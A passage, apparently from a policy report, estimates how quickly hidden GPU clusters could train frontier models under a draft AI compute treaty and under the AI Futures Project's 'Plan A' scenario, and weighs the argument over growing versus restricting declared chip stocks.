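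The draft treaty would register the largest clusters first. Scher and colleagues expect to register all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They don't expect to have found the smallest covered clusters until the second year, although the treaty gives countries only 120 days to declare them all. Based on their run times, a hidden cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, so it could finish at about the time it was found.

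### Plan A's secret project

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the plan has to work even if China hides as many chips as it can. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. The branch where China cheats uses a smaller figure, about 500,000 out of a world total of 200 million at the start of 2029.

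A project with half a million H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training in 29 days, so it would break out almost immediately under the draft treaty's definition. Plan A estimates more than a decade for the same project because it measures the time to superintelligence, which requires years of research as well as one large training run.

Readers of the scenario questioned this figure, since the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The project replied that research speed depends heavily on compute, of which the hidden project has very little. A rough calculation partly supports this. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would have gone to AI research, 200 times what the hidden project has. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, the hidden project would need about 14 years to do one year of that research.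 But no single developer would have had all of that compute, and if the leader had a fifth of it, the hidden project would need only about six years. If the hidden project also had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the supplement's median, it would need less than four. A decade is therefore plausible but at the optimistic end.

Plan A is meant to keep hidden projects weak by letting the declared side grow. It adds chips under inspection but restricts new algorithms, because ideas, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this builds up "dry tinder", a huge stock of declared chips that governments could quickly turn to forbidden research if the deal collapsed. In the discussion of the scenario's release, one contributor to it says he or she would rather restrict the supply of chips, and guesses that this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

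Cutting the declared chip total would lengthen breakout at declared sites but make every hidden chip matter more. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.05 percent of Plan A's world total. If an agreement cut the declared total to 2 million H100-equivalents, the same cluster would equal 5 percent of it, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites to give the same assurance.
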